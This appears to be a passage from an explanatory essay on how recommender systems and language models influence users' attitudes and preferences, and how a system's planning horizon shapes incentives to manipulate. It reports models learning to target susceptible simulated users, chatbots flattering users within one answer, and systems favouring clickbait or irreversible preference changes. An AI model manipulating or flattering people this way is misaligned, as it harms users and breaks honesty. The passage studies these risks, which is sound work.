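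There is also evidence that recommenders affect people's attitudes. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, tweets from the engagement feed left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, but the study measured this right after reading. Carroll's 2022 paper cites experiments in which displayed content affected moods, beliefs and preferences, but says that nobody had measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence recommenders have in practice. The language models that learned to target susceptible users did so with simulated users. The evidence that systems can influence people is therefore stronger than the evidence that long-term optimisation has taught systems to change people's preferences.

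### Why a short horizon is not enough

A system that plans only a short way ahead can't learn forms of influence that take longer, and it has less time to make up the reward it loses while influencing someone. With Bob, planning only one or two steps ahead removes the gain from converting him. Conversely, the 2024 paper proves that in a simple class of cases with a single irreversible change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change if the changed person gives a higher average reward in the long run, however much reward it loses at first.

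But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will favor it. A longer horizon can include that loss of trust in the objective, and YouTube tried one partly to avoid clickbait. Shortening the horizon to prevent slow manipulation can therefore encourage this kind of influence.

It can also be hard to tell how short a system's horizon is. InstructGPT's training ended each episode after a single answer, so the model could not learn a plan for changing a user over months. A chatbot trained the same way can still flatter a user within one answer. If its developers choose rewards or versions that bring users back, their choices can also favour long-term influence that the training algorithm does not optimise for. Meta made a choice of this kind when it picked the Love reaction partly for its link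 with return visits.
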